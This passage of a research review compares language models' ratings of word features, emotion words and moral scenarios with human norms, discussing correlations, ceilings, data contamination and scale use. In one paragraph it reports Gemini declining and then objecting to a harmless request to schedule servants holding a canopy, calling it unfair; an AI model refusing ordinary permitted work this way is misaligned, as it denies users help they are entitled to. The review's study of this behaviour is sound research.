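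In a 2026 experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models that had produced the free descriptions to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, using statements of the form "I relate this word to [X]". The human ratings came from a 2017 study in which Troche, Crutch and Reilly extended their earlier list of 400 nouns. Each model rated every noun ten times, with the words in a different order each time. The table shows how closely the ratings from seven of the models correlate with people's average ratings.

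| Model | Sensory | Internal | Social | Motor | Magnitude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.839 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.760 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.883 | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.119 | 0.576 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.846 | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.432 | 0.567 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.495 | 0.637 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.807 | 0.717 | 0.828 | 0.375 | 0.580 | 0.703 |
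| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.300 | 0.693 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.551 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.161 | 0.736 | 0.710 | 0.528 | 0.464 | 0.341 |

The sensory column averages five dimensions, including colour, touch and sound. The internal column averages emotion, polarity (how positive or negative a word is), morality and thought, and the magnitude column averages space, quantity and time. The motor and social columns each report a single dimension.

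The strongest models no longer have the earlier weakness on sensory dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the highest average, does better on sensory dimensions than on internal ones. Sensory scores increase greatly with model size. Llama 3.1 goes from −0.161 with 8 billion parameters to 0.729 with 70 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 goes from −0.086 with 4 billion to 0.704 with 27 billion. Scores on the internal and social dimensions change much less, and even the smallest models reach nearly 0.6 on them.

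Models still do poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.119 on the motor dimension, and Llama does slightly worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion. But these scores come from a single question about self-motion, so ambiguous wording could explain much of this.

Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from the choice of statistic. Xu, Peng and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, while Chlapanis and colleagues used Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, calculated both for eight models and found that Pearson's was considerably higher for taste and smell. Most words have almost no taste or smell, so their ranks depend on tiny differences near zero, whereas Pearson's gives more weight to clear cases such as "lemon". By either statistic, all eight models did worse on the senses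 than on most Glasgow dimensions. The choice of statistic can't explain why large and small models differ so much in Chlapanis and colleagues' newer experiment, because they scored all the models the same way.

The list of 751 nouns also mixes concrete and abstract words. Concrete words tend to get higher ratings for colour, touch and visual form, so a model can again improve its results by telling the two groups apart. The published scores pool all the nouns, so we can't tell how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates abstract nouns on sensory features.

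It is unclear how much learning from images contributes to this. In Xu, Peng and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers measured how closely people's ratings on each dimension followed their ratings for sight, from 0.69 for imageability to about zero for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions with a strong link to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across dimensions. It accounted for 26% of the variation between PaLM 2 and Gemini.

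But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and size alone can raise sensory scores sharply. Conde, González and colleagues found that models trained on images rated the visual aspects of words no better than other models did. In the newer experiment, Qwen3-VL 8B, which can process images, scored 0.300 on sensory dimensions, while the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.807. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training. Still, a model clearly doesn't need images to predict how people rate colour and touch.

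### How large is the remaining gap?

Chlapanis and colleagues give two human ceilings for the rating experiment, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.13 below the first and 0.02 below the second.

The appendix gives ceilings for individual dimensions, ranging from 0.62 for polarity to 0.91 for visual form. Their average could reach 0.89 only if nearly all the others were at the top of that range, so 0.78 fits these figures better. The 0.89 may instead be the highest correlation a model could reach with a single panel. If two panels of about 24 people correlate at 0.78 because each panel's averages contain some chance error, a model that gave the averages without any error would correlate with either panel at √0.78, or about 0.88.

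If that is the explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicts one panel's ratings about as well as another panel would, but a perfect model could still do noticeably better. Either way, the gap is far smaller than in the free descriptions of abstract nouns, where even the best model fell about 0.6 short. Most of the change comes from the models' higher scores, but some comes from the lower ceiling.

### Why naming the dimension helps

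A rating question names the quality to be judged, so a model asked how strongly "nightmare" relates to emotion only has to choose a number. When asked to list four properties of a nightmare, the model also has to select the properties, and it may list sleep and horror films but leave out emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover qualities such as emotion when a question names them, but do not list them unprompted as people do.

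The scoring adds to the difference. In free description, the categories' shares add up to 100%, so every extra verbal association lowers the share for feelings. A rating task scores each quality separately, so a high score for one doesn't lower the score for another.

Ratings also depend less on personal experience. People who have had very different nightmares would probably all rate "nightmare" as highly emotional. Someone born without a sense of smell could rate "rose" correctly for smell from what other people have told them. A language model is in a similar position, and changing the wording to "human beings" makes the task explicitly about predicting people's answers. A good score therefore shows that a model has some information about people's concepts, but not that it uses those concepts when it isn't asked about them.

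Naming a dimension in the question can only bring out information that the model has learned. Conde, González and colleagues report that people rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B were given the same question, and GPT-4o answered 4.49 while Gemma-2-9B answered 0.01.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation is not affected by a constant difference between two sets of ratings, or by how much of the scale each set uses. In this invented example, people and two models rate four words from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), with 5 as neutral.

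| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| torture | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| delay | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| pencil | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| picnic | 7 | 9 | 5.5 |

Both models' ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with people's ratings. But Model A's ratings are all two points higher than people's, so it rates a delay as neutral and a pencil as rather good. Model B compresses the scale so much that it rates torture as only slightly bad. A system that acted only on ratings below 2 would never react to torture under either model.

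Real models can either understate or exaggerate the difference in concreteness between words. On the 1-to-7 Glasgow concreteness scale, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 and "bid" 3.42. Conde, González and colleagues found that a small Llama model rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50, while GPT-4o exaggerated the difference, rating them 7 and 2.96.

Hagihara and Miyazawa looked for such differences with a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares how often people (P) and a model (Q) use each part of the scale:

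JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL measures how far each distribution is from M. The divergence is 0 when the model uses each score as often as people do. When GPT-4o mini rated how easily one can physically interact with things, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83, but the divergence was 0.39, one of the larger values. The model ranked the words in roughly the same order as people did but spread them over the scale quite differently. A model could also have a divergence of 0 and still give the scores to the wrong words, so both measures are worth reporting.

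Even a model that ranks words much as people do can give misleading results when researchers relate its ratings to another measure, such as the age at which children learn words. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and the models' ratings reflect this. But the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), a summary of Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, reports that some models exaggerate how strongly features like concreteness are associated with early learning.

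A high score may also depend on which norms the researchers chose. Xu, Peng and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other published norms for the same or similar qualities. Most results were similar. For example, GPT-4's correlation for concreteness fell from 0.93 to 0.87. But Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15, even though people's ratings in the two sets of norms correlated at about 0.6.

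### Published norms in the training data

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms, like many others, are free to download. If these tables were in a model's training data, the model may partly be recalling the published ratings, which is called data contamination. Models have memorized similar material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a chosen result.

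Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, looked for signs that models had memorized published word ratings. They had four models rate 390 words on 11 qualities and invited them to use decimals, because the published averages have two or more decimal places. The models answered almost entirely in whole and half numbers and never reproduced the published figures. Yet the newer models' ratings, averaged over ten per word, had correlations above 0.9 with people's ratings on about half the qualities.

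The lack of decimals is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen the norms. Conde, Grandury and colleagues report that GPT-4o still tended to give whole numbers after researchers trained it on 2,000 human ratings with decimals. A model can evidently learn from a table of ratings without repeating its format.

Kello and colleagues have a better argument against contamination, based on the pattern of the scores. The models did worst on arousal, dominance and humour, and generally did worse on qualities where people's ratings varied more. The Glasgow norms list arousal and dominance alongside valence, so a model that had memorised the table should do about equally well on all three. Contamination also can't easily explain why the 2023 models did better on the Glasgow dimensions than on the Lancaster ones, since both sets were already public.

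Models can predict ratings for unfamiliar words. In *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages*, Kewenig, Skipper and Vigliocco (2025) trained a network on about 36,000 English concreteness ratings. They then used it to predict ratings for a list of Estonian words and phrases not used in training, working from English translations. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.68. But the network had learned from human ratings of other words, which is a milder form of the same advantage.

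Contamination could still make models look better at ratings than at free descriptions. A published table of norms pairs each word with the number that a rating question asks for. It would be much harder for a model to turn published percentages of emotional or social answers into a human-like description of "nightmare". The surest check is to collect new human ratings for words that no published table covers, as Conde, Grandury and colleagues advise. The ratings behind the 14-dimension experiment have been public since 2017, so its scores may somewhat overstate how well the models would do on words without published ratings.

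## How close are models and people on emotion words?

Models agree closely with people about how pleasant a word is, and less closely about how exciting or calming it is. It is harder to tell whether they judge how similar emotions are the way people do, because the largest studies either give no exact scores for emotion words or use videos instead of words. Neither kind of agreement would mean that a model draws on feelings when it describes a word.

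A model could have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose people rate words from 1 to 9 for valence (pleasantness) and arousal, and give both "rage" and "terror" a 2 for valence and an 8 for arousal, but give "gloom" a 2 for valence and a 3 for arousal. A model that reproduced all six ratings could rank gloom as calmer than the other two, but could not distinguish rage from terror by those ratings alone. It would also need to have learned, for example, that angry people tend to attack and frightened people tend to run away. Even then, it might describe "gloom" with synonyms and bad weather, and leave out what it is like to feel gloomy.

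Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions it takes to tell emotions apart. Some use only valence and arousal, while others use a handful of basic emotions. According to *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), Cowen and Keltner found 27 distinct dimensions in people's reports of how videos made them feel.

### Ratings of words and pictures

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and four smaller models the same word and picture rating tasks that people had done in earlier studies. The words came from ANEW, a set of norms published in 1999, for which other psychologists later collected ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The pictures came from two collections, OASIS and NAPS. Each model did each task twenty times, and the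 researchers correlated its average rating for each item with people's average.

| GPT-4o's ratings | Correlation with people's |
|---|---|
| Words, valence | 0.90 |
| Words, arousal | 0.79 |
| Words, five basic emotions | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| OASIS pictures, valence | 0.89 |
| OASIS pictures, arousal | 0.81 |

GPT-4o did about as well on words as on pictures. But ANEW covers ordinary vocabulary, so the word scores measure how well the model judges the emotional side of words in general, not how well it understands names of emotions such as "dread". The ANEW norms have also been public for over 25 years and may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

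Ogg and colleagues conclude that models match people better on the five basic emotions than on valence and arousal. But GPT-4o's valence score for words falls within the range for the five emotions, so the difference for words comes almost entirely from arousal. Arousal was the weakest scale across all the models, at 0.59 to 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for happiness. Earlier tests on general word norms also found arousal harder than valence.

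Even the arousal scores may somewhat overstate how closely models match people. People find very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures more arousing than neutral ones, so a graph of arousal against valence looks like a V, and GPT-4o's ratings of the OASIS pictures formed a similar V. A model could therefore predict arousal fairly well just from how far a picture is from neutral, but it would overestimate arousal for pleasant, calm pictures, such as one of a sleeping cat.

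Models agree less with people on arousal partly because people agree less with each other about it. *REGARD* (2026), a study of emotional tone in text written by language models, had three people rate each of 300 items and compared their average rating with that of two models. The correlation was 0.845 for valence and 0.565 for arousal. Agreement among the people was 0.527 for valence and 0.284 for arousal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

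A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If we treat the agreement figure, α, as the reliability of a single rater, then even a model that predicted people's true average perfectly would correlate with the average of three raters at only

√(3α / (1 + 2α))

This gives limits of about 0.88 for valence and 0.74 for arousal. The judges fell 0.03 short of the limit on valence and 0.17 short on arousal, so disagreement among people explains only part of the weakness on arousal. The two judges also differed from each other on arousal, with a correlation of 0.461.

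### Why models' answers vary less than people's

Ogg and colleagues found that, in every comparison, a model's twenty ratings of an item varied less than people's ratings. They measured variation by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Suppose five people rate the pleasantness of "solitude" as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and a model answers 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Both average 5, so a correlation between averages would count this as perfect agreement about "solitude", even though the standard deviation is about 2.3 for the people and 0.6 for the model.

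People's ratings vary because some dread being alone and others long for it. As with the free descriptions, repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering many times, and they differ only because the model picks each answer partly at random. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the answer, to 1.0. A higher temperature would probably spread the ratings out more, but it wouldn't make them more like those of twenty different people. Someone who rates "solitude" low because they hate being alone will probably rate "hermit" low too, whereas random variation in a model's answer to one question doesn't affect its answer to the next.

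The narrow spread matters most for using models in place of human participants, one of the uses that prompted the study. Twenty runs of GPT-4o might give a good estimate of how pleasant people find a word on average but miss the minority whom it upsets. The researchers also dropped any item that set off a model's content filter. If these were the most disturbing items, the results provide little evidence about the words and pictures that people react to most strongly.

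Scoring models against a single expected answer also hides how much people's answers vary. *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs* argues that studies of emotion in images have reached conflicting results partly because they overlook plausible responses other than the expected one. For example, a model that calls a picture of an empty beach lonely may be wrong by the average rating but still agree with many of the people who saw the picture.

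### Similarity between emotion words

Studdiford and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between emotion words and concrete ones. They repeated their analysis of 128 objects with 213 emotion words, including "dread", "love", "alienation" and "rage". Each question named one word and asked which of two others was more similar to it. From the answers, they placed the words in a space of 30 dimensions, so that words a model often chose as similar lay close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's arrangement to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated

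R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total variation in the human arrangement)

An R² of 1 means the two arrangements match exactly. On objects, the best open model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, scored 0.492, and the worst, GPT-J, scored 0.025. The researchers published the scores for emotion words only as points on a graph, so their differences from the object scores can't be calculated exactly.

Even exact scores would be hard to compare without a human ceiling for each list. A model can also raise its score by separating broad groups, such as animals from furniture among the concrete nouns, or "love" and "joy" from "dread" and "rage" among the emotion words, just as it can on lists that mix concrete and abstract words. A fairer test of whether a model arranges emotions as people do would score the unpleasant words separately.

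In the study, similar kinds of model did well on both lists. Embedding size correlated with R² at 0.54 for object names and 0.56 for emotion words. For the amount of text a model can take in at once, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.31. If emotion words required something quite different from object names, we might expect larger differences between the two lists.

Training a model to follow instructions raised scores on both lists, perhaps more on emotion words. After allowing for other differences between models, the estimated effect was 0.135 for objects and 0.235 for emotion words, but the difference between these estimates is close to the limit of what chance could produce. On objects, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.104 before instruction training and 0.459 after it. Part of such gains may come from understanding the task rather than from having more human-like concepts, because a model that has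 only learned to continue text may answer these questions badly even if it represents the words well.

### Millions of choices between videos

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the odd-one-out method to 2,180 short videos that evoke emotions. Changde Du also led the earlier study of 1,854 objects. Llama 3.1, which handles only text, made 5.5 million choices from captions of the videos, and Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million from the videos themselves. The researchers summarised each model's choices by scoring every video on 30 dimensions.

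The researchers had no human choices to compare with these, so they simulated some from existing ratings. People had already rated every video on 34 emotion categories, such as amusement and horror, and on 14 broader qualities, such as valence and arousal. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the videos' ratings and used it to determine the odd one out. This assumes that people would choose based on the same qualities they had rated, but someone might instead pick a video as the odd one out because it was the only one with animals.

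The models' choices still reflected human emotion categories, although nobody had given the models those categories. The researchers labelled each video with the emotion that people had rated highest, then found the centre of each emotion's videos in the 30-dimensional space. The labelled emotion's centre was among the three nearest to the video for 72.43% of videos with Llama and 70.14% with Qwen, compared with about 9% by guessing. The simulated human choices reached 98.58%, but this comparison favours them because they came from the same ratings as the labels.

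Some of the dimensions are easy to recognise. Both models had one for adoration, which was high for cute animals, and one for triumph. Qwen separated romance from sexual desire, while Llama did not. Llama had a dimension for lack of control, which was high for disasters. The researchers counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any human rating, a much lower threshold than the 0.4 used in the study of objects.

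The researchers also compared the results with brain scans of five people watching the videos. Qwen's dimensions predicted activity in regions involved in emotion better than either people's own ratings or Llama's dimensions did. They take the advantage over Llama as evidence that a model needs visual experience to organise emotion as the brain does. A simpler explanation is that Qwen was given the same videos that the people in the scanner watched, while Llama was given only captions.

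A later version, *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, adds 30,000 odd-one-out choices made by 100 people, so measuring agreement no longer depends on simulated choices. The scores again appear only in a graph. The later version also makes a weaker claim about the brain, that the model predicts activity in social and emotional regions with an accuracy "matching or exceeding" that of human ratings. It compares Qwen's dimensions with the output of an image-recognition network and finds that Qwen's do better in higher brain regions. This makes it less likely that Qwen does well only because it represents what the videos look like.

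We can't learn much about emotion words from either version. Llama's captions come closest, but a caption describes an event, such as a car crash, and the model has to predict how people would feel about it. A model could do this well and still place "dread" too close to "disgust". Another model might have learned from dictionaries and novels how emotion words relate to one another, but misjudge how a particular scene would make people feel.

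### Emotion inside the models

Researchers can also look for an arrangement of emotions in a model's internal states, without asking it to rate or choose anything. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) compares these states, layer by layer, with the way people organise emotions, colours, musical pitches and tastes. It describes the human-like arrangement as transient, so someone who examined only one layer could miss it or wrongly assume that it is present throughout the model.

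Goodfire's *the shape of stories inside neural networks*, a post by a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that emotions lie along a curved structure and that models track the emotional course of simple stories as they read. A single straight direction for pleasantness, from bad to good, would capture only part of such a curve.

Finding an arrangement is weaker evidence than showing that it affects what a model writes. *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether models encode emotion in a human-like way and whether the same features can be used to control it. Chlapanis and colleagues had some success with control. When they strengthened an emotion feature in Gemma 3 4B, the model mentioned feelings more often.

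Ratings and similarity judgments can't reveal the shortage of feelings in models' free descriptions, because both tasks specify what the model should consider. According to Du and colleagues, the models' sensitivity to emotion comes from regularities in how people express themselves, not from experience.

To see how much models' abilities to rate, compare and freely describe emotion words differ, researchers would need to test the same models on all three tasks with the same words. The 118 emotion words that Chlapanis and colleagues took from an earlier study would suit this well, because people have already described them. But the published scores combine those words with other abstract ones, so we don't know whether models leave out feelings even when they describe words that name feelings.

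## How close are they on moral and other evaluative words?

Emotion words such as "dread" name feelings, but people use evaluative words such as "cruel" to judge things. Models rank actions by morality in almost the same order as people do, but they agree less closely on how good or bad each action is. Nearly all the evidence comes from descriptions of situations, which people and models rate on one scale from immoral to moral. There is far less evidence about individual words such as "cruel" or "dignity".

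### Thin and thick words

All evaluative words express approval or disapproval, but some also describe what they evaluate. Philosophers call words that do both, such as "cruel", "generous" and "tactful", thick. They call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin, because calling an act bad hardly describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person puts themselves ahead of others to some degree.

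Philosophers dispute the boundary. Some think disapproval is part of what "selfish" means, and others think people merely tend to use the word disapprovingly. "Justice" is hard to classify because whether it is thick or thin depends on how one defines those terms, as Kyle explains in *Justice, thick versus thin*.

Thick words are the harder test for a model. As with "rage" and "terror", a model could match people's ratings of how unpleasant "cowardly" and "stingy" are without being able to tell a cowardly act from a stingy one. It would also have to learn how much of the described quality something needs before the word applies, which can depend on the setting. For example, a remark that is rude at a funeral may be harmless in a pub. Societies can also differ so much in how they understand courage that they have different concepts of it.

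The philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can learn to apply such a word correctly to new cases without understanding the values behind it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who couldn't imagine caring about the sexual morality behind "lewd" might learn which acts people had called lewd but fail to predict the next one. The argument is controversial, partly because it depends on whether value words follow a pattern that an outsider could learn. A language model is an unusual outsider because it has learned from a great deal of text by people who hold these values.

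### The neighbours of "dignity"

In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) looked up the words whose embeddings were most similar to that of each of three value words. They did this with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method based on word counts, and with word2vec and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The table gives the three nearest neighbours, with the original spellings.

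| Word | LSA | Word2vec | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| dignity | respect, happiness, fellow | dignified, decency, sanctity | decency, honor, esteem |
| fairness | prosecuter, incriminate, fingerprinted | impartiality, honesty, integrity | fair, unfair, justice |
| well-being | disengagement, 1935, controversy | health, welfare, carers | wellfare, thrivingness, happiness |

The OpenAI embeddings give mostly sensible neighbours, with some oddities. "Farness" is the fifth-nearest neighbour of "fairness", presumably because the spellings are similar. Embeddings also often place opposites close together, and here "disgrace" is about as close to "dignity" (0.626) as "respect" is (0.625).

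Khamassi and colleagues conclude that the embeddings represent these values differently from people. But they didn't compare the embeddings' lists of neighbours with lists made by people, who might also name "unfair" as a word close to "fairness". They cite earlier work that drew a similar conclusion from ordinary words such as "dog", so the oddities may have little to do with values.

Models also differ in how they organise moral vocabulary. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) had each model arrange 15 ethical concepts along dimensions of its own choosing. Several separated positive from negative concepts, while others separated personal character from justice in society, or what is permissible from what is obligatory.

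### Knowing what a word means and recognising a case

Two people can agree that cruelty means causing needless suffering and still disagree about whether it is cruel to keep a parrot in a cage, because only one of them thinks the parrot suffers. Similarly, a model can define a word as people do but misjudge a case or not notice that the word applies.

Khamassi and colleagues gave seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 and 2024. Three of the prompts asked directly about dignity. One asked whether a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa had violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. Another asked why, in Kant's ethics, using a person as a means is an affront to their dignity. All three chatbots answered all three prompts well.

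The other four prompts involved a value only implicitly. In one, a wealthy family on a picnic is missing one of the four poles for their canopy, so they have their two servants take turns holding up the corner. The question is how often the servants should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot suggested a schedule, although both had just explained Kant's objection to treating people as tools. Across repeated attempts, Gemini first declined, calling the work unfair, then suggested a schedule, and later objected that the arrangement threatened the servants' dignity.

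The researchers counted nine of the twelve answers to these four prompts as failures, one as a success and two as mixed. But only the canopy prompt really tests whether a chatbot recognises a threat to dignity. One of the others asked for a rental contract for a house that an earthquake had left unfit to live in, and another asked for a recipe for fish that had thawed during a power cut. The last asked whether a mayor should keep funding two charities. Each charity's figures were favourable, but the combined figures looked unfavourable because the charities served different groups. A chatbot could fail any of these three by overlooking a fact or misreading a statistic, even if it understood dignity well.

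The researchers also decided for themselves what the right answers were. If asked how often the servants should swap, many people might also suggest a schedule. All three chatbots are now several generations old.

Even so, the difference between the two kinds of prompt resembles the difference between ratings and free descriptions, where models did much better once the question named the quality. Most research on models' moral judgement could not detect a model's failure to notice a value. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers mainly test whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. The questions in such tests usually make clear that something moral is at stake.

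### Ratings of moral situations

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The paper used 464 short scenarios from five published papers, in which people had already rated how moral or immoral each one was. The scenarios included shouting at a waiter, taking someone else's parking space and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 other scenarios as examples, GPT-3.5 produced ratings that correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

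Chatbots are often reluctant to judge single words, so scenarios suit them better. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) asked ChatGPT whether loud shouting was moral. ChatGPT answered that it depended on the situation, even when given two worked examples.

Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgements may be easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5's judgements differed from people's where other considerations mattered. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, although people did. The coaches hurt nobody, so condemning them requires seeing them as "disloyal", which is a thick word.

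The wide range of the scenarios also helps explain the high correlation. As with mixed lists of words, a model could score well just by separating two broad groups, here good deeds and bad ones. The 0.95 therefore doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 ranks wrong acts among themselves. It also concerns a thin question, how moral something is, which a model could answer well without knowing which acts people would call disloyal or stingy.

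### The same order but a different verdict

A model's moral ratings can correlate perfectly with people's even when the two disagree about which acts are wrong. In this invented example, people and a model rate four acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), where 0 separates acceptable acts from wrong ones.

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| stealing from a charity box | −3 | −1.5 |
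| reading a partner's messages | −1 | 0.5 |
| jumping a queue | −0.5 | 1 |
| returning a lost umbrella | 2 | 3.5 |

The model's ratings are always 1.5 points higher than people's, so the correlation is exactly 1. But people rate three of these acts as wrong (below 0), while the model rates only one that way. An assistant that refused to help only with acts the model rated below 0 would help someone read their partner's messages.

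The mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two sets of ratings, does reveal the problem. It has three parts:

error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (product of spreads) × (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation, and a spread is the standard deviation of one set of ratings. In the example, the spreads are equal and r is 1, so all of the 2.25 error comes from the difference in averages. A correlation gives only the r in the last part, so it doesn't show this error.

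A study led by Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University found this kind of disagreement in real models. It compared 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 used in the 2023 study (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The predictions were again highly correlated with people's ratings, but they clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

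This pattern mostly moves ratings away from the line between acceptable and wrong, unlike the shift in the invented example. If people consider an act wrong and a model rates it even lower, the verdict is the same. The verdict is most likely to change for neutral acts, which a model might rate as good. Exaggeration could still do harm when a system has to compare two wrongs, for example if it treated a white lie as nearly as bad as fraud.

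One model also used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while people's ratings had 57. Some of this difference is expected, because averages over many people are seldom exactly equal and models favour round numbers. But Ohio State University reports that ChatGPT gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, which rounding can't explain.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss these criticisms in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They collected new ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people, a sample representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, and GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.97. They also repeatedly split the human sample in half. The two halves differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario, and this difference was always statistically significant,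 so a statistically significant gap between a model and people can still be small.

The models' errors look larger than that, however. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 1.00, which corresponds to a typical error of about one point on the scale from −4 to 4. Qwen-3-32B had the smallest mean squared error, 0.57, which corresponds to about three quarters of a point. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.23, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

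Dillion and colleagues found no significant overall tendency for GPT-5 to rate scenarios too high or too low, and suggest that newer models may have less of this bias. But their test could miss the pattern Grizzard's team found, because ratings that are too high for good acts and too low for bad ones would cancel out in the average.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5 uses the scale differently from people. If both sets of ratings had the same average and a spread of 2.5, an assumed but plausible figure, a correlation of 0.97 would produce an error of 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 0.03, or about 0.38. With equal averages, the rest of the reported 1.00 would have to come from a difference in spread. The calculation doesn't show whether GPT-5 stretches or compresses the scale, but stretching would fit the earlier pattern.

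### Changed scenarios and different countries

A model might also score well because it has seen similar scenarios before. Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested this by slightly rewording 30 scenarios from the 2023 study so that their meaning changed. Models agreed with people less on the altered versions. Dillion and colleagues object that some of these made little sense, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 altered scenarios of their own, which varied the harm, the help, the intention or the victim's vulnerability but were meant to remain coherent. Models' correlations with people were 0.89 to 0.95 on these, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals.

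They also reanalysed the scenarios of Schröder and colleagues. Models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the altered versions than on the originals. When they allowed for how confusing people found each scenario and how much people's ratings varied, the difference fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to a full point. Confusing scenarios probably explain much of the drop in agreement, but possibly not all of it.

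Models predict family values in different countries less accurately. Dillion and colleagues used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers correlated at 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama 3.3 70B's correlated at 0.50. The survey data came out after both models' training had ended, so they are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

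The models weren't consistently more accurate on Western countries than on non-Western ones. Both were among their most accurate on the United States and Italy, and among their least accurate on Japan and France. Llama's best results were for India and South Africa, and one of GPT-4.1's worst was for Denmark. GPT-4.1 had a larger mean squared error than Llama, 0.43 compared with 0.34, despite its higher correlation. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.97 for moral scenarios. Average answers about family life probably vary less than ratings of acts that range from serious harm to rescue, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

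A single answer from a model can also match only some of the people in a country. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* draws on an earlier study of students who spoke Persian as a first language and English as a second. The students considered a runaway trolley that they could stop by pushing a man in front of it or divert by flipping a switch. About 39% chose to do nothing, 34% to flip the switch and 27% to push the man, so no single answer could have matched most of them. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch.

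### Different kinds of good

The thin word "good" can apply to a deed, a sentence or a watch, and people have little trouble keeping these uses apart. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models do the same. It used sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the sentences for morality and for grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but several open models mixed the two up.

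| Correlation | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's moral ratings with people's moral ratings | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Model's grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Model's grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

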